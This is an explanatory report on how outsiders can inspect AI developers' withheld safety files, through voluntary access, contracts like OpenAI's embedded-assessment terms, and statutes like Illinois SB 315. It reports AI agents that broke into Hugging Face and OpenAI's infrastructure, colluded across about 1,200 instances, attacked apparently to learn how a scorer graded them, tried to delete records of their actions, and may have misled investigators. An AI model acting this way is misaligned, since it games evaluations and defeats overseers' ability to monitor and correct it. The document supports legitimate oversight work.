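# Inspection rights over AI safety files that developers or governments withhold

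## What safety files are, who wants to read them and who can refuse

A safety file is any internal document or log that bears on the safety of an AI developer's models or practices. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff create safety files as they test each model for dangerous abilities, log what goes wrong, and argue over whether the model is safe enough to use. Most of these files stay inside the company.

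Outsiders want to read these files because developers have commercial reasons to judge their own products favorably, while people who never see the evidence carry much of the risk. At present, outsiders mostly read what the developer agrees to show them. An inspection right is an enforceable entitlement to see records, whereas ordinary access is something the holder grants and can withdraw. The right is tested when a holder refuses to show the records. That holder may be the developer, the inspector's own government or a foreign state. This problem arose in accounting, banking and arms control long before it arose in AI.

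### What the files contain

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists more than thirty sources of information that an auditor might need. The internal records among them fall into roughly seven kinds.

| Kind of file | What it contains | Why a published model report cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Scores from tests of a model's abilities and safeguards, with the prompts, scoring rules and logs of its outputs | A published score usually comes without the full test conditions or the runs that the developer left out |
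| Incident reports and logs | What a system did, when, and how staff responded | A report issued at a model's release cannot cover later incidents, and models that never go on sale may have no report |
| Safety cases | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe | A summary gives critics the conclusion without the evidence they would need to attack it |
| Risk assessments and unredacted risk reports | The staff's view of how harm could occur and how likely it is | Public versions omit sensitive passages, and readers cannot judge what the cuts hide |
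| Monitoring records | Alerts about model behaviour and what reviewers did with them | A description of a monitoring system does not show how often it failed |
| Computing records | Which training runs used which hardware, and how much of it | A report on one model gives no sign of models that the developer has not announced |
| Decision records | Board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads | Published policies set out the rules, and staff may not have followed them |

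Published model reports, often called system cards, can contain very little detail. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers on openness, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The relevant passage of the system card mentioned public information, material from partners, and material from users and trainers, and gave little further detail.

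Fuller public reports would help, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that reports alone would be enough. A reader cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful over time, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI developers or promote auditing, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the point about withheld results holds regardless.

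### Reading a file and testing a model

Access to documents differs from access to a model, and a developer can grant one while refusing the other. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between model access, information about the model, and time. Model access ranges from "black-box" (the tester types in questions and reads the answers) to "white-box" (the tester can examine and alter the model's internal workings). Time can also limit an evaluation. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's government testing institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

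Someone who tests a model may discover that it can write working attack code, but would need the developer's files to learn whether the developer already knew, who approved the release anyway, or what the model did last month inside the company's own network. Reading files without access to the model also leaves questions unanswered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators read records of what the agents had done but could not question the model involved. Most outside scrutiny so far has consisted of tests through an external interface, so even an evaluator that has long tested a company's models may have read very few of its files.

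### The parties

The developer writes the files and usually holds them. An auditor is a private body that is independent of the developer and checks its safety claims and practices. Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, come closest to doing this work today.

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the developer. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that, by October 2026, California's attorney general and a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI, while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating the whole industry.

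Government testing institutes employ public servants but are not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by arrangement with the companies, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

The government of the country where the developer is based, or home government, can demand files for itself and keep them from others. For instance, it can classify a record so that only people with clearance can read it. The US government has already influenced who can use a model. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request, to partners the administration had approved, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. A foreign government may want files from a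 developer outside its borders, or it may use a law called a blocking statute to forbid firms on its own territory to hand records to foreign authorities.

People disagree about whether private or public inspectors should do most of the reading. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary skills, and that a state that both regulates AI and conducts every audit would hold a great deal of power over the industry. These are decent reasons to choose private auditors, but such auditors cannot compel anyone to open the files unless a contract or statute gives them that power.

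### A favour, a contract or a statute

A developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the UK institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second such decision within a month. An institute that relies on goodwill can do little more than complain about such refusals.

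A contractual right is stronger because a court or an arbitrator can enforce it, but it covers only what the contract says. The terms of a four-month assessment that Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November 2026 let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). When exceptions are that broad and the developer decides when they apply, the contract gives the assessor little more than voluntary access would.

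A statutory inspection right applies whether or not the holder of the files agrees. Legislators may let officials enter premises and read records, as American law does for nuclear plants and banks. They may also give a regulator compulsory process, which is the power to make legally binding demands for records, such as subpoenas, enforced by a court or a fine. Some newer AI laws instead require the developer to hire an auditor, which guarantees an audit but not necessarily the auditor's access to any particular file.

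### Why developers keep files secret

Much of the secrecy is legitimate. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Training methods are also worth stealing, and even limited access can reveal them. Charnock and colleagues, writing on model access, point out that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can work out parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

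Other files are dangerous to share. A record of how testers got past a safeguard against biological weapons or cyberattacks also serves as instructions for doing so, and developers already leave such details out of their public reports. Logs may contain users' private conversations, which privacy law protects. Export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, which complicates the work of multinational audit teams.

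An honest incident report also creates legal exposure because it may become an exhibit in a lawsuit. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot when California filed a separate suit over the July hacking, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that expects outsiders to read its files may write fewer candid ones, or invite fewer outsiders in. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the hacking and acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from such invitations had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

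Other industries have ways to let an inspector read secret material without taking a copy. In company mergers, specialists examine the other side's confidential records in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space, and stay out of any decision where the knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. Non-disclosure agreements, supervised devices and temporary accounts serve a similar purpose. Brundage and colleagues recommend most of these methods for AI. They work reasonably well against theft and the spread of hazardous details, where the harm comes from copies getting out. They do much less to limit legal exposure, because a regulator who reads evidence of an offence in a locked room still knows about it.

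A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, the details of how a developer trains a model are commercially valuable and may also explain why the model deceives its users. An exemption for all trade secrets would therefore keep much of the evidence from evaluators.

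### How a holder refuses

Refusal covers any act that keeps a requested record from the inspector, whatever the motive. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. No court has ruled on these claims, and a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

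Delay can have the same effect as denial, even when nobody intends it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got, but if they had stuck to two days, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

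A holder can also narrow the scope of an inspection, giving full access to everything within it but leaving out the interesting material. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

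The last way to withhold a record is to not disclose that it exists. Suppose a developer trains a model for internal use, finds that it behaves badly, and leaves it off the list of models it gives the auditor. The auditor asks for the test results of every model on the list and receives them all. Nobody has denied a request or redacted anything, but the auditor does not know that the unlisted model's file exists.

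### Four questions for any inspection right

Brundage and colleagues want audit agreements to fix in advance what auditors may examine, to send disputes to an independent mediator, to let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from unjustified refusals, and, at the highest levels of assurance, to include ways of detecting withheld records. These proposals translate into four questions that apply to any inspection right, whether it comes from a contract, a statute or a treaty:

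1. Is there a duty to disclose?
2. Does someone other than the refuser rule on objections?
3. Does refusal cost more than disclosure?
4. Can the inspector tell that something is missing?

Unless the holder of a safety file has a duty to give access, an inspector who sees the file this year has no claim to see it next year. If the duty has exceptions, someone has to decide when they apply. In their paper on embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should get whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. This is better than unexplained refusal because evaluators can at least criticize a bad reason. But if the developer also decides whether its reason is good enough, it can stretch the exception to cover whatever it needs to withhold.

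A holder that looks only at money will withhold a record if disclosing it would cost more, in lawsuits, lost sales or delayed products, than the expected penalty for withholding it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the inspector discovers the record is missing. If the penalty is $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the holder will withhold any record that would cost it more than that to disclose. If the inspector has no means of discovering that a record is missing, the expected penalty is zero and raising the penalty won't deter withholding.

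Detection is currently the weakest of the four. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would spend months gathering direct evidence but could still miss an undisclosed training run or a determined effort at concealment. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that this was not yet feasible.

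Strength on three of the questions does not make up for weakness on the fourth, because the holder chooses how to refuse. A developer facing a clear duty, a strict court and heavy fines can avoid all three by leaving the record off the list if nobody is likely to notice. If omissions are likely to be noticed but fines are small, it can refuse openly and pay. Some rights with such a weakness will still get many files released, since most files embarrass nobody and a holder may hand them over to avoid a dispute. The weakness matters when disclosure would do the holder serious harm, as it likely would with an incident log that shows a developer losing control of its models.

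## Access by agreement: what a developer can still refuse

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In a paper for the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it. But METR sent only one person, who examined only some of the monitoring systems.

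A second embedded assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood learned in six days there. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work. Outsiders could hardly have established this without OpenAI's records.

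### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not examine the break-in, which took place between July 13 and July 19, although it was relevant to how far they could trust their transcripts. Many agents had been trying to edit or delete the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent succeeded, but they could not rule it out, and they noted that the break-in could have given the agents new ways to do it.

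In other places, the investigators had to take OpenAI's word. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the server that agents had been using to leave each other messages, which wiped the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date. OpenAI formally stated that they were missing no critical steps from the interim period and that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI's statements may well be true, but the three investigators had only six days and no direct access to the infrastructure data, so they could do little to check them.

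The volume of material was also a problem. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The right to inspect a large volume of files is worth less to an inspector who has neither the staff nor reliable tools to read them.

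OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, on intellectual property grounds, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This was an improvement on June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

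Developers that grant access voluntarily sometimes let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried a similar statement about redactions. These cases don't show what happens when a developer badly wants to keep a particular file secret.

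### The promise of employee-like access

The Hugging Face attack led to much larger promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

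Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as access comparable to that of staff who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. METR gave a similar definition in October. Mother Jones reported that METR asked for the code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would typically have, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

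By September 22, OpenAI had published its own expectations for safety assessors. Constantin (2026) counted four areas of work and seven principles in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One of the principles would give a developer time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole that thieves could exploit, but less sense for a merely embarrassing finding, such as a safety test that staff skipped, because publishing that would not help attackers.

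Evaluators have also begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for this kind of work, endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. One assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has undertaken to document its working conditions using the Forum's AEF-1 standard. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare how much access each developer gave, but the standard binds only developers that agree to it.

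Later in September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described its part as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is a much weaker commitment than Altman's, because a short assessment of a few controls would satisfy it, even if the assessor saw far less than an employee does.

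When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, it presented them as support for its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and suspected that the company was retreating from it. Anthropic does not appear to have published comparable terms for its own embedded evaluators, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will honor Amodei's pledge any better than OpenAI honors Altman's.

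### The November terms

OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside models as they run. The table below combines Apollo's and Transluce's announcements with OpenAI's terms as thezvi, NPR and Mother Jones reported them. "Unreported" means none of these accounts gives the term.

| Term | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
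| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unreported; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December | Unreported |
| Files | Selected training data, evaluation results, records of training changes, flagged behaviour | Transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records, for that run | Selected alignment evaluations, transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
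| Staff contact | Pre-approved staff; Apollo can ask for others | Unreported | Pre-approved researchers | Unreported |
| Who decides further requests | OpenAI, which can cite infeasibility, security or intellectual property | METR sets priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI | Unreported |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unreported | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information | Unreported |
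| Publication | Two reports | Unreported | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Escalation | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, or the committee directly | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes the general procedure in a set of protocols that also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disclosure.

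Transluce published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce warns that this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

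The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, according to Wijk and colleagues. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could not tell the public. Its full report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act. That is useful, but customers and governments would still depend on a body within OpenAI's own structure.

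METR's agreement is narrow in a different way. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. The two sides still have to agree on the scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than inspection, because it is mainly for the staff whose models it studies. thezvi, citing The Information, says OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

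In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack messages may be the best record of what staff thought before anyone prepared a file for outsiders. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

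OpenAI defends the pilots as a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer follow-up assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results influence release decisions. The pilots already have some value, since Transluce expects to see internal information that evaluators have not generally had. But the parties have not settled the details of the later assessment, and OpenAI can still decline to go ahead with it.

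### When an employee tells an assessor something

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what its researchers learn from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. If the engineer approached Apollo first and is not on the pre-approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing the claim in substance. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can listen but cannot publish the claim based on that conversation. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation confirming the claim, or look for the monitor's logs, which OpenAI holds. If OpenAI refuses to provide either, the public may learn that it declined an attestation,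 but not that a team switched off a monitor.

Some rule of this kind makes sense because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened or know only part of it. An attestation obliges someone at OpenAI to check the claim and makes the company answerable for it. A false formal statement is also riskier for a company than a vague reply. The rule still lets Apollo use the engineer's account to request a particular week's logs, which it might not otherwise have thought to do.

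Even so, OpenAI gets a veto where assessors need staff most. Assessors who already have the documents can prove a finding without the engineer, but those who lack them depend on people to reveal that a file exists. OpenAI can keep findings that rely on such disclosures out of print by declining to confirm them and withholding the log. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally, but OpenAI makes the decision in both cases.

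### Can publicity replace a power to compel?

Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar "meta-transparency" rights, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. These rights are an advance on the June arrangement, under which METR needed OpenAI's approval for its entire text. They also make it tempting to argue that an assessor needs no legal power, because a developer will hand over a file rather than have its refusal published.

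There is some evidence that the prospect of a published complaint may help outsiders get access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the fuller transcripts after they pointed out the gaps. But OpenAI also wanted a credible account of an attack that had already damaged its reputation, so this one case cannot show how much the publicity mattered.

In theory, publicity could push developers to release most of their files. If readers assumed the worst about every withheld file, a developer with a harmless file would release it to escape suspicion. Readers would then think worse of the remaining refusals, and the developer with the next least harmful file would release it too. Eventually only the worst files would stay secret, and everyone would know that they were the worst.

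Developers have honest reasons to refuse access to a file, such as protecting trade secrets or hazardous details, so readers who see "declined on security grounds" cannot tell whether a developer is hiding something. A developer with something to hide can give the same explanation, and it will do so if disclosing the file would hurt it more than the bad press from refusing.

Lawsuits make disclosure riskier for developers. Charnock and colleagues recall that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report about a breach. A developer could expect to have to hand over an assessor's notes in the same way, so it might reasonably prefer press coverage of its refusal to having a damaging log appear in an assessor's report.

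Assessors also have reasons to soften their complaints. Wijk and colleagues admit that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers. Transluce hopes to do a second, deeper assessment, and OpenAI will decide whether to allow it after reading Transluce's account of what OpenAI refused in the first. Publicity also comes late. A report published after a four-month assessment may reveal a refusal from the first week only after the model has long been in use. Publicity does not help with files that the assessor never knew to request.

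Publicity probably gets assessors the files that a developer is only mildly reluctant to share, but it is no reassurance about the rest. An auditor's complaint about missing evidence has more force in financial auditing, because a company cannot easily do without the auditor's opinion. No customer or lender yet insists that OpenAI obtain a clean report from Apollo.

### The three dismissals

Access to staff also depends on what staff think will happen to them if they talk. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Thezvi reports that they had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

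All three researchers have publicly objected to the pilots that followed. They regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Koch (2026) used the dismissals to argue against self-policing in a Fortune article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch's organisation helps AI whistleblowers and the dismissed researchers have a grievance, so neither source is neutral, but the researchers did see the negotiations from inside.

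The two accounts could both be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an investigator something the investigator needed to know. It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI was right to dismiss these three. But an engineer who saw the dismissals may well decide to say nothing to the next assessor, even when the agreement permits the conversation. A contract could reduce this fear by listing what staff may disclose and forbidding the developer to punish them for disclosing it.

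### What a stronger contract would say

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on access rights, security rules, the evaluator's independence and legal protections before work begins. Their most useful proposal is to tie the evaluator's access to that of employees doing similar work, a standard that METR's "agreed access" lacks. In a dispute, an arbitrator could then check the company's permission records, which would usually show whether such an employee can open the file.

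Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Developers change their models and internal tools so often that a six-week assessment can soon be out of date. A permanent assessor also gives staff less opportunity to tidy up before a visit. They would accept periodic visits of flexible length where continuous assessment is not yet possible.

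They say assessors should examine at least how a developer monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls restrict those agents, and whether its models are aligned. The November pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None focuses mainly on permissions and security controls, even though agents escaped OpenAI's controls in July.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer see each report before publication and redact only information that meets a narrow definition of sensitive. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms come fairly close to this. The developer would also have to publish a reply stating which recommendations it would adopt. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for the reply, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such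 as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Boards and trusts can overrule executives, but they belong to the organisation that wants to withhold the file. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They do not require this immediately, perhaps because requiring it now would make developers less willing to sign.

To ease the same worry among developers, Charnock and colleagues also mention a weaker option, an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. This would undo much of the rest of the agreement, because the developer could read a draft, see that it was damaging and leave. Charnock and colleagues leave the clause out of their main recommendations, and an evaluator should not agree to one without keeping the right to publish what it has already found.

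They also concede that voluntary assessments can penalise the wrong companies. A developer that admits evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that one refusing them avoids. Better drafting can ease the position of developers that agree to an assessment, but it cannot make the others open their files.

### When the developer breaks the contract

If a developer refuses to produce an incident log that a contract clearly entitles an assessor to see, the usual remedy in American law is money to cover the assessor's loss. An assessor that charges no fee, such as Transluce, would have lost little beyond some staff time. The people whom the log might have warned could lose much more, but they did not sign the contract and generally cannot sue under it.

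If money would be an inadequate remedy, a court can instead order a party to do what it promised. Judges have discretion over such orders, and the promise must be definite enough to enforce. A promise to produce every incident report from a given quarter might qualify, but a promise of "deep access" probably would not. The case could also easily take longer than a six-week pilot.

The assessor would often have no case. Under its terms, Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, so the contract allows OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI also stays within Apollo's terms when it invokes one of their exceptions in good faith.

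A better-drafted agreement could appoint an outside arbitrator who must rule within days, and preserve the assessor's right to publish if the developer ends the agreement. It could also set in advance a sum the developer would owe for each refusal. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. An unpaid assessor's loss is too small to justify a sum that would matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

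These clauses would help an assessor while a contract lasts, if the developer is willing to sign one. When the contract expires, the developer can decline to renew it, much as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stopped giving the UK institute early access to their new models.

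## Using United States law to obtain a developer's safety files

A statute can bind a developer that would never sign a contract with an auditor, or that would let one lapse. By early December 2026, three American states had laws written for developers of the largest AI models, but only Illinois required those developers to hire an auditor. A bill in Congress would give auditors more than the Illinois law does. Officials can also demand safety files under much older laws that weren't written for AI, and for now these are the better way to obtain a file that a developer wants to withhold.

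| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives which records? | A hired auditor gets the materials it reasonably needs; the state gets incident reports, risk summaries and a redacted audit report | The state gets incident reports and risk summaries | Much as in California | Auditors get records, staff and systems; the Commerce Department gets reports and, for the biggest developers, supporting files |
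| What may the developer redact? | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | The same | Much as in California | Similar material, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| Who sees the unredacted copy? | The auditor | No outsider by right | Much as in California | The auditor and the Commerce Department |
| What happens on refusal? | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can sue | The US attorney general can seek up to $1 million a day and a court order |
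| When does the duty begin? | 2027 for registration, 2028 for audits | January 2026 | January 2027 | A year after enactment for audits, probably later for licensed verifiers |

### What an Illinois auditor may read

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from January 1, 2028. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and large developers must register with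 the state from that day.

The audit checks whether the developer complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including security, incident response and risks from models used only inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The auditor therefore mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises, and the wording of those promises affects what the auditor can read. The auditor clearly needs the alert log if the developer promised to review every monitoring alert within a day, but a developer that promised "appropriate" monitoring can argue that a description of the system is enough.

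The access clause is fairly strong. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The clause has no exception for trade secrets or national security, but the developer can protect such material by imposing security rules, such as a ban on copying, limits on taking notes, or a requirement to read the files on its premises. An auditor could work under most of these rules when reading a safety case, but they would seriously hinder checking several thousand log entries, and the Act does not require them to be reasonable. The clause also mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to question staff or query a live system has a weaker claim.

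### Whether the Illinois auditor can enforce access

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for violations of the Act. The Act creates no private right of action, so auditors, customers and injured people cannot sue under it. An auditor could still sue for breach of contract if the developer had promised in the contract to provide a missing file, because the Act leaves other legal remedies in place.

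Even the attorney general would have difficulty penalizing a developer for denying a file to its auditor. The Act lists the failures that can lead to a penalty, such as not publishing a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident and not having the required audit, but denying the auditor a file is not among them. The state would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the law requires. This is a decent argument, since the access clause and the audit duty are in the same subsection. But the developer could reply that it hired a qualified auditor, received a signed report and withheld only material the auditor did not reasonably need.

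A judge would at least settle that dispute, but if the state won, the developer would owe at most $1 million for a first violation. The Act does not mention court orders to hand over a file, so a developer could pay the penalty and still withhold the file.

A developer's duty to be audited therefore doesn't give the auditor a right to compel access. Suppose a mortgage requires the homeowner to have the boiler inspected every year. If the homeowner locks the cellar, the inspector can't get a court order to open it. Only the lender can enforce the requirement, and it may never hear about the locked door. Similarly, an Illinois auditor can't force a developer to hand over files. Only the state can enforce the audit requirement, and it may never learn that the developer withheld them.

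Illinois has a reasonable chance of learning that a developer refused its auditor access, because the auditor must describe the information it reviewed and any material departure from the section it audits. A breach of the access clause would be such a departure. The auditor could also refuse to sign, which would leave the developer without the report it needs. The strength of this threat depends on the auditor's independence. The developer chooses the auditor, however, and the Act does not stop it from choosing a more obliging one the next year. The state does not license AI auditors or approve each appointment.

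### What Illinois officials see

The developer receives the audit report first and has 30 days to publish it with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer can still redact it. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as its security concerns allow, but the Act does not name anyone to check whether the justification is true. The attorney general could sue, arguing that an overly redacted report does not comply with the Act, but would have to do so without knowing what was redacted.

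Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to obtain some of these papers by other means, such as a subpoena. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. It has no matching duty to keep the underlying logs and test results, so it could discard them while it still has the report.

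Developers have a reason to redact heavily. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege before their first audit. An audit report written with that advice in mind may give the state much less information than the auditor gathered.

### Incident reports in California and New York

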